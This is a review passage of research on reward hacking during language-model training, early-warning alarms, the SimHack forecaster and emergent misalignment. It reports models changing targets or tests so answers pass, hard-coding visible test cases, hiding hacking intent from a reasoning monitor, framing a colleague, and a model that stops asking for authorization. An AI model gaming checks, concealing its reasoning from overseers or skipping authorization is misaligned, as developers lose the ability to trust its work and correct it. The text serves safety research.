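An exploit that seems to arise during reinforcement learning may have been learned earlier. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a number game. The model receives several numbers and a target, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. It returns one file with its answer and another with the test, and it can cheat by editing either. Because the arithmetic can be checked exactly, the researchers always know whether a passing answer actually solves the problem.

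When trained on the game with reinforcement alone, only two of eight models with 3 to 8 billion weights learned to hack. The other six got better at the game. One of the two that hacked, Qwen2.5-3B, could not reach 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

Next, Khalifa and colleagues trained the models to imitate worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, as many developers do before reinforcement. They kept only the examples that passed the tests, about 15,600. In 1.2 per cent of these, o4-mini had cheated without anyone asking it to. The models' hacking rates were still close to zero when reinforcement began, but most of the larger models then learned to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not hacked before, ended with a hacking rate of 96 per cent. It cheated by making the test accept any answer, as o4-mini had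 sometimes done. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement, and its honest success rate rose to about 78 per cent. A small difference in early training determined how the run ended, as high path dependence would predict. A developer who tested the model trained with those examples just before reinforcement would have had little warning, because it cheated very rarely at that point.

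The share of cheating examples also mattered, and the researchers tested 5, 10 and 20 per cent in sets of 2,000 examples. Llama-3.2-3B, which had hacked less than a fifth of the time after the original mixture, reached about 80 per cent with all three shares, and larger shares only made the hacking start sooner. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent hacking with the 5 per cent share and at around half with the higher shares.

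In the two models that hacked after reinforcement alone, hacking began as honest success levelled off. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which needed the imitation stage before they hacked, honest success dropped as hacking rose.

The cheating carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden, and had another language model identify cheats among the solutions that passed the visible tests. The share judged to be cheats rose over the whole of this training from 4 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B it was still 3 per cent after imitation training and reached 17 per cent only after reinforcement learning. The highest share on harder LeetCode problems was 14 per cent. These figures are approximate, because the judge's agreement with human reviewers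 was only moderate to substantial.

The training had taught the models something broader than a single way to cheat. On the new problems, they tended to hard-code the answers to the visible cases instead of disabling the test. One program for summing squares returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3, 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, and zero for everything else.

In *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at the non-profit lab EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but had more trouble than they expected getting reinforcement to produce hacking. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. This fits poorly with the rise in Qwen3-8B, though that model had first seen examples of cheating. How fast hacking spreads seems to depend a good deal on the model and on how similar the loopholes are.

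### Reports from large laboratories

Developers of the most advanced models also see hacking during training. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack in its production coding tasks then behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion weights (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all the models learned to hack under most settings. When the models knew of the hacks only from about 70,000 invented documents used in earlier training, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

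The wider misbehaviour varied between tests. In one test, which gives a model the chance to frame a colleague, the rate reached 65 per cent in one Olmo run, but the average over all the tests was usually well below 15 per cent. Beigi and colleagues saw other kinds of misbehaviour begin to rise at about the same point in training as sustained hacking. This suggests that learning an exploit on one task can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere, without a long delay.

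In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported that a reasoning model's hacking changed during training. As Khalifa and colleagues recount, the model first learned overt hacks such as rewriting the grading script. Under more optimization pressure, it kept hacking at a high rate but concealed its intentions when writing out its reasoning. Deng and colleagues explain that this can happen when developers make a monitor for hacking part of the reward. Open hacking then no longer earns reward, and hidden hacking replaces it. Similarly, in the hide-and-seek project, which Baker also led, box surfing became worthwhile only after the hiders locked the ramps.

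Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. In a later assessment of a cybersecurity incident, Anthropic said that reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder to reduce as models advance.

Newer models can hack less than older ones. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked on 37.5 per cent of coding problems with no honest solution, against 45 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were instructed not to hack, the rates were 20 and 37.5 per cent respectively. These results compare finished models, so they cannot show when during training a hack appeared.

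The trend toward more complicated exploits may be more relevant to timing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that several sources report that exploits are taking more steps and that the steps are becoming more complex. If developers close the simple loopholes, the ones that remain will be those a model rarely stumbles on, and these are the most likely to appear late.

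### How far this resembles grokking

Reward hacking resembles grokking mainly in that a model can switch methods while its reward rule stays the same. The main difference is that in Beigi and colleagues' run, the training reward rose as hacking spread, so ordinary pressure to score higher is enough to explain the switch.

The arithmetic networks also had to build their waves from random weights, whereas Wu and Tang found that their models already had an internal direction separating taking a shortcut from doing a task properly. They located it using sentences unrelated to programming. Activity along this direction rose with hacking, but the direction itself hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 before and after reinforcement training (1 would mean no change). Reinforcement seems to have made more use of a distinction the model had already learned from text, which takes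 a smaller change than learning a new one.

Many reinforcement learning methods include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from giving its outputs very different probabilities from those the starting model would give. Most of the KL penalties that Golechha and colleagues tried did not prevent hacking. In two pairs of runs, the model with the higher penalty more often appeared to reason honestly about the problem and then submitted a hack. The researchers did not repeat these comparisons enough to be sure of the cause, but the pattern makes sense because a hack may take only a few lines of code. A model can therefore stay close to its original behaviour over most of the text and still change the part that earns the reward.

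The nearest thing to a late transition in these experiments is what Golechha and colleagues call double ascent. In several long runs, a model learned to hack, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and with further training it learned to hack again more reliably. A reader compared this to grokking and suggested checking whether the second hack used different internal representations. The researchers had no explanation and thought it might be a quirk of the training method. Whatever the cause, the model's performance broke down rather than settled between the two rises, and the model hacked both before and after the collapse.

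An exploit would be a true late transition only if the loophole had been open from the start and the reward rule had stayed fixed. The model would solve most problems honestly for a long time, with a steady score on a complete set of held-out tests, and then that score would fall as the exploit took over. If the training reward rose at the same moment, the exploit would have taken over because it scored higher, and the model would have taken a long time to find it. If the reward stayed flat, the cause would be something like weight decay, which would be much closer to grokking.

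The advantage calculation suggests that the first kind of late case is possible but slow. If 14 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed honestly, one succeeds by an exploit and one fails, the exploit's advantage is 0.26, compared with 3.87 when it is the only success. If the model tries the exploit once in 100,000 attempts, then at 256 attempts a step it will come up about once every 390 steps. A run of 200 steps would probably never include it, and a run of many thousands would include it often but reinforce it weakly each time.

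In Wu and Tang's experiment, Phi-4-mini solved easy and medium problems honestly for all 200 steps, even though it could have rewritten the tests throughout. It is a good candidate for a longer run, as are the six models that played the number game honestly under reinforcement alone. Training any of them for a hundred times as long, with the loophole still open, would test whether honest solving lasts.

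## Whether an early checkpoint predicts the finished model

Developers can rarely afford to train a model far past its planned length to see whether its good behaviour lasts, so they test checkpoints along the way. A reassuring result can mislead them. An exploit may appear only later, as box surfing did after about 380 million games of hide-and-seek. The weights may already contain a method that does not yet visibly affect the answers, like the partly formed rule for modular addition. Or further training may remove a good habit, as it removed in-context learning from the small networks that labelled handwritten characters.

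Safety habits can also disappear during training. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), a Llama model at first asked for authorization in 49 per cent of the test cases that called for it. After a stage of supervised training it asked in 4 per cent, and after the final stage it never asked. Over the same training, its score for finding relevant evidence rose from 11 to 87 per cent, so developers who followed only that score would have seen steady improvement.

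### Alarms for grokking

Grokking is a convenient test of whether anyone can predict a late change, because researchers can produce it on demand. The alarm that Xu proposes uses the curvature measure from the arithmetic experiments:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert w_{AB} - w_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert}$$

Here $w_{AB}$ and $w_{BA}$ are the weights after updates on batches $A$ and $B$ in the two possible orders, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on those batches. Xu takes the median over several random pairs of batches. The alarm goes off when the median exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

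Xu tried this on transformers that turned commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on others that tracked how deeply brackets are nested. Of the 13 command runs, 12 grokked. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of them, and the other grokked at step 2,500 with no alarm. In the 15 bracket runs that grokked, the alarm came 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking.

The alarm gives little idea of how long the wait will be. Three of the command runs had identical settings apart from the random seed. Their alarms went off at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500, and they grokked at steps 1,800, 16,000 and 4,000. Across all the command runs, Xu fits the warning time with

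$$\Delta t = 0.149 \, t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18}$$

where $t_{\text{grok}}$ is the step at which the network groks. Because the exponent is above 1, Xu argues that the warning becomes proportionally longer when training is slow, which is when developers need it most. But an alarm that always went off at step 1,500 would produce the same pattern. It would give a network that groks at step 3,000 a warning lasting half its training, and one that groks at step 30,000 a warning lasting 95 per cent of it. The real alarms came close to this, since they all went off between steps 700 and 3,000 while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. The formula also breaks down for long runs. For the slowest one, it implies about 140,000 steps of warning before an event at step 115,000.

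Xu reports no false positives among six control runs, but counts a false positive as a control that grokked rather than one in which the alarm went off. In the arithmetic experiments, the measure also rose well past the tenfold threshold on the two operations that never generalized. Xu acknowledges that the two groups can be told apart only in retrospect.

Another of Xu's signals, which compares the strongest directions among ten successive weight updates, was better tested. The gap between the second and third strongest shrank before grokking in all 12 arithmetic runs, by a factor of 40 on average, but in only one of 12 controls. However, the controls had no weight decay, so the shrinking gap may reflect weight decay rather than upcoming generalization. The two operations that failed to grok despite weight decay would have been a fairer comparison.

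Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did count false alarms. They followed the probabilities that a network gave to the right answers on 100 fixed training examples. Over each short stretch of training, they fitted a simple linear rule to the way these probabilities changed. Their alarm goes off when the rule fits much worse than it usually does in the same run. They tested it on 17 new runs of modular addition, of which five grokked:

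| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit 5 times its baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Misfit 10 times its baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Misfit 20 times its baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

They chose the rule that requires a tenfold misfit twice in a row. It gave a median warning of 1,068 steps, with an uncertainty range of 142 to 2,426. On another set of random seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs. They tried halving the learning rate whenever the alarm went off, but this did not reliably speed up generalization.

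An alarm of this quality would be of little use if late transitions are rare. Suppose one run in a hundred will have a late transition, and the alarm goes off in 80 per cent of those runs and in half of the others. Only about 1.6 per cent of alarms would then be followed by a transition.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a signal that separated, 100 to 200 epochs in advance, networks that grokked from those that did not. But the signal's characteristic drop is visible only when the researchers align the runs by when each one grokked, which nobody monitoring a live run would know.

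### Simulating the spread of an exploit

Forecasting is more useful in reinforcement learning, where developers would like to know before a run starts when the model will begin to game its reward. Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict this, using their 325 runs on programming problems. The runs cover 33 training recipes and more than 19.3 million attempts. A recipe is the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

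The initial hacking rate was not enough to predict the onset. A model that hacked more before training could take much longer to reach the onset, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. In Prime Intellect's experiment, where only the hidden word changed, the words did take over in order of their initial frequency.

SimHack does not simulate the network's weights. For each problem, it stores the probability that an attempt will be correct, the probability that it will be a hack, and the probability that it will be neither. At each simulated step, it takes the problems that the recipe schedules and randomly draws the outcomes of, say, 16 attempts at each. It scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, as the real training algorithm does. Then it adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the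 batch, because a model that learns to cheat on one problem may cheat more on others. In simplified form,

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the table of probabilities, $B_t$ is the set of sampled outcomes, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and $\beta$ adds new ones, including those that spread from other problems.

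Because hacks are rare at first, runs of the same recipe can begin reinforcing them at quite different times. SimHack therefore simulates each recipe 100 times and reports a range of onset times.

The simulator must first learn $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from real runs on the same problems, with every attempt labelled as correct, a hack or neither. For their main test, Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights to forecast eight recipes for a model with 4 billion. They also had to estimate the larger model's starting probabilities from 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems. That is about a million attempts, roughly 20 times as many as in a typical training run, though they had to make them only once.

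SimHack's forecast of the median onset, the step at which hacking takes over, was off by 11.3 per cent on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5 per cent, which shows how much runs of the same recipe vary. One of the eight recipes had an error of zero under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

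A cautious developer would care more about how early hacking might begin than about when it typically begins. SimHack was barely better than the five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset of hacking. It was more useful for choosing between recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to pick four ways of ordering the problems, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four standard orders.

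SimHack forecasts the spread of an exploit that developers already know how to detect. It cannot represent an exploit that nobody has found, and its runs lasted only a few hundred steps. It therefore supports the claim that hacking follows regular dynamics more strongly than the claim that developers can foresee a new exploit that appears late in a long run.

Barez and colleagues describe another forecaster, fitted to measurements of training dynamics, that predicts future reward hacking with an ROC-AUC of 0.82. Given one run that will go on to hack and one that won't, it ranks the first as riskier 82 per cent of the time. They also describe a 2023 study that used smaller models and early checkpoints to forecast whether a large model would memorize particular passages. There, a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used for a trial run, whereas a missed warning leads to training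 a full model that leaks the passage.

### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on specialized data, can also change behaviour late. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In the original 2025 experiment, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people when asked unrelated questions.

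*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated this with 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure programs and another on secure ones for about 40 steps, using two random seeds. At intervals they had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions.

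Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. In these seven cases, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding skill, on average, by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became detectable. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned 93 per cent by step 8, and its general behaviour then deteriorated sharply. A developer who checked that run at step 8 would have seen no sign of misalignment.

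The timing depended on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6 per cent of the task. The timing also depended on what they measured. In two of the runs on insecure code, the models became less truthful when they had learned 6 per cent of the skill or none of it.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, which kept at least 90 per cent of the skill in five of the seven cases. They consider a checkpoint safe if its scores do not differ significantly from those of the secure-code copy, a test that could miss a small difference. When they tried adversarial prompts on models they had stopped early, DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code copy, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the version trained to the end. Adversarial prompts could apparently already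 elicit the misbehaviour from a checkpoint that had passed the ordinary test.

Trial runs on small models can mislead, because model size can change the result. SimHack's forecasts carried over from a model with 0.6 billion weights to one with 4 billion, but a developer who tried the insecure code on a small model would probably have concluded that it was harmless.

### Trying to reach a different end state

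If the misalignment depends on the route training takes, a different route might avoid it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some lowered and then restarted it, and others cycled it up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run fitted the training data better than the other and yet behaved better on other questions. Such a pair could mean the better-behaved run had found a different solution.

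The largest gap of this kind was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only about 2 points on 320 questions, so the larger gap was probably noise. The runs that fitted the risky advice more closely were also more misaligned in nearly every case. The researchers note that the runs might have reached different solutions that all lead to misalignment.

For this one model and dataset, the result suggests low path dependence with respect to the schedule. That would help developers predict one run from another, but it does not make an early checkpoint a good guide to the finished model, because misalignment grew as training continued.

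Before fine-tuning a model, Zhang and colleagues recorded its internal activity as it read each test question, and used this to predict how harmful its answer would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in harmfulness between questions. Developers could use such predictions to decide which questions to test most heavily, though they would also need to know what the model will be trained on.

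Some findings about emergent misalignment seem fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

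They also checked an internal warning sign from earlier work, a sudden turn in the direction the weights are moving. They saw a turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and nothing similar appeared in the later phases, so a developer relying on this sign would have been misled.

### What a checkpoint can tell a developer

Across these studies, the general direction of a run was easier to predict than its timing. Under every schedule Zhang and colleagues tried, a closer fit to harmful data went with worse behaviour, and SimHack ranked recipes by risk fairly well. Some internal features were also stable. For example, the direction separating shortcuts from proper work hardly changed while small models learned to hack. How often a model acts on such a feature varies much more. Qwen2.5-7B went from almost no hacking to 96 per cent in the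 number game, and the Llama model stopped asking for authorization altogether.

Repeated testing helps distinguish a lasting change from a fluctuation. In one of Xu's bracket runs, accuracy on new sequences first passed 98 per cent at step 900 but did not stay there until step 11,900. *SafeBranch* (2026) trained agents to act safely in simulated environments, and one method's safety score dipped at step 70 and peaked at step 90. That test had only 32 tasks and one random seed, and at that size a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points. A developer would need to repeat the test with more tasks before treating such a dip as real.

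The number of tests needed depends on how much training remains. In the earlier example, an exploit earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.7. An exploit that starts with a small probability $p$ then takes about $1/(0.3p)$ steps to reach half of all attempts. If 10,000 steps remain, an exploit that starts with a probability above 1 in 3,000 has time to reach that level. Developers who see no exploit in $n$ attempts can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about $3/n$, so they would need about 9,000 attempts without the exploit to rule this out.

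Real training can be much faster than the formula, which gives about 1,100 steps for an exploit that starts at 0.31 per cent. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the word "copper" started at that rate and appeared in half the stories after 45 steps. Developers would have to estimate the speed from comparable runs, as SimHack does.

Internal measurements can reveal a method a model is learning before it affects behaviour, as excluded loss did in modular addition, but only if researchers know what to look for. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm based on a model's internal representations. On 468 checkpoints not used to fit it, the alarm matched a separate behavioural safety score 96.4 per cent of the time on whether a checkpoint was dangerous. The alarm is therefore a good second check on a checkpoint's current state, but this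 result doesn't show that it can predict later behaviour.

A monitor that watches fixed features can also become outdated. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of internal features that control emergent misalignment and discouraged the model from strengthening them. This reduced misalignment by up to 95 per cent. The misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers, so a monitor watching only the original features could have missed it.

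Testers can also try to bring out a hidden behaviour with adversarial prompts, which exposed the difference between the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein stopped early. Or they can copy a checkpoint and train the copy briefly on a reward with a known flaw. Beigi and colleagues' model had almost stopped hacking on complete tests, but it returned to hacking within 22 steps when the flawed tests came back.

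### Measuring how often a settled property reverses

None of these studies shows how often a safety-relevant property that seems settled later reverses. Most use few random seeds and end soon after the change being studied. To test this directly, researchers could train about 100 copies of a small model, each with a different seed, on programming problems whose tests have a known loophole. They would keep the reward rule and the mix of problems fixed and run each copy for ten times as long as usual.

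Before starting, the researchers would choose a few properties to track, such as solving problems honestly, asking before taking a risky action, and telling the truth about unrelated matters. They would call a property settled if it stayed on the same side of a chosen threshold throughout the second tenth of the run. A reversal would count only if the property later crossed the threshold, stayed across it for three checkpoints in a row, and did the same on a second set of questions. Without this rule, a 1 per cent chance of a false crossing from noise at each of 50 checkpoints would make 39 per cent of runs appear to reverse at least once.

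The number of seeds matters because identical settings can lead to different results, as they did when Lin and Wang trained networks on the checkerboard task. If none of 100 runs reversed, the true reversal rate would probably be below 3 per cent. After ten runs without a reversal, it could still be as high as 26 per cent.

The smaller model in Deng and colleagues' experiments took about 13 GPU-hours per run, so 100 runs of ten times the length would take about 13,000 GPU-hours. That would be manageable, since their whole dataset took about 9,000.

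A second group of runs with the loophole closed would help separate the causes. Reversals only in the runs with the loophole open would point to the reward, while reversals in both groups would point to weight decay, noise or the optimizer. Researchers could also use these runs to test whether any early measurement predicts which models later change, provided they recorded their forecasts from the early checkpoints before looking at the later ones.
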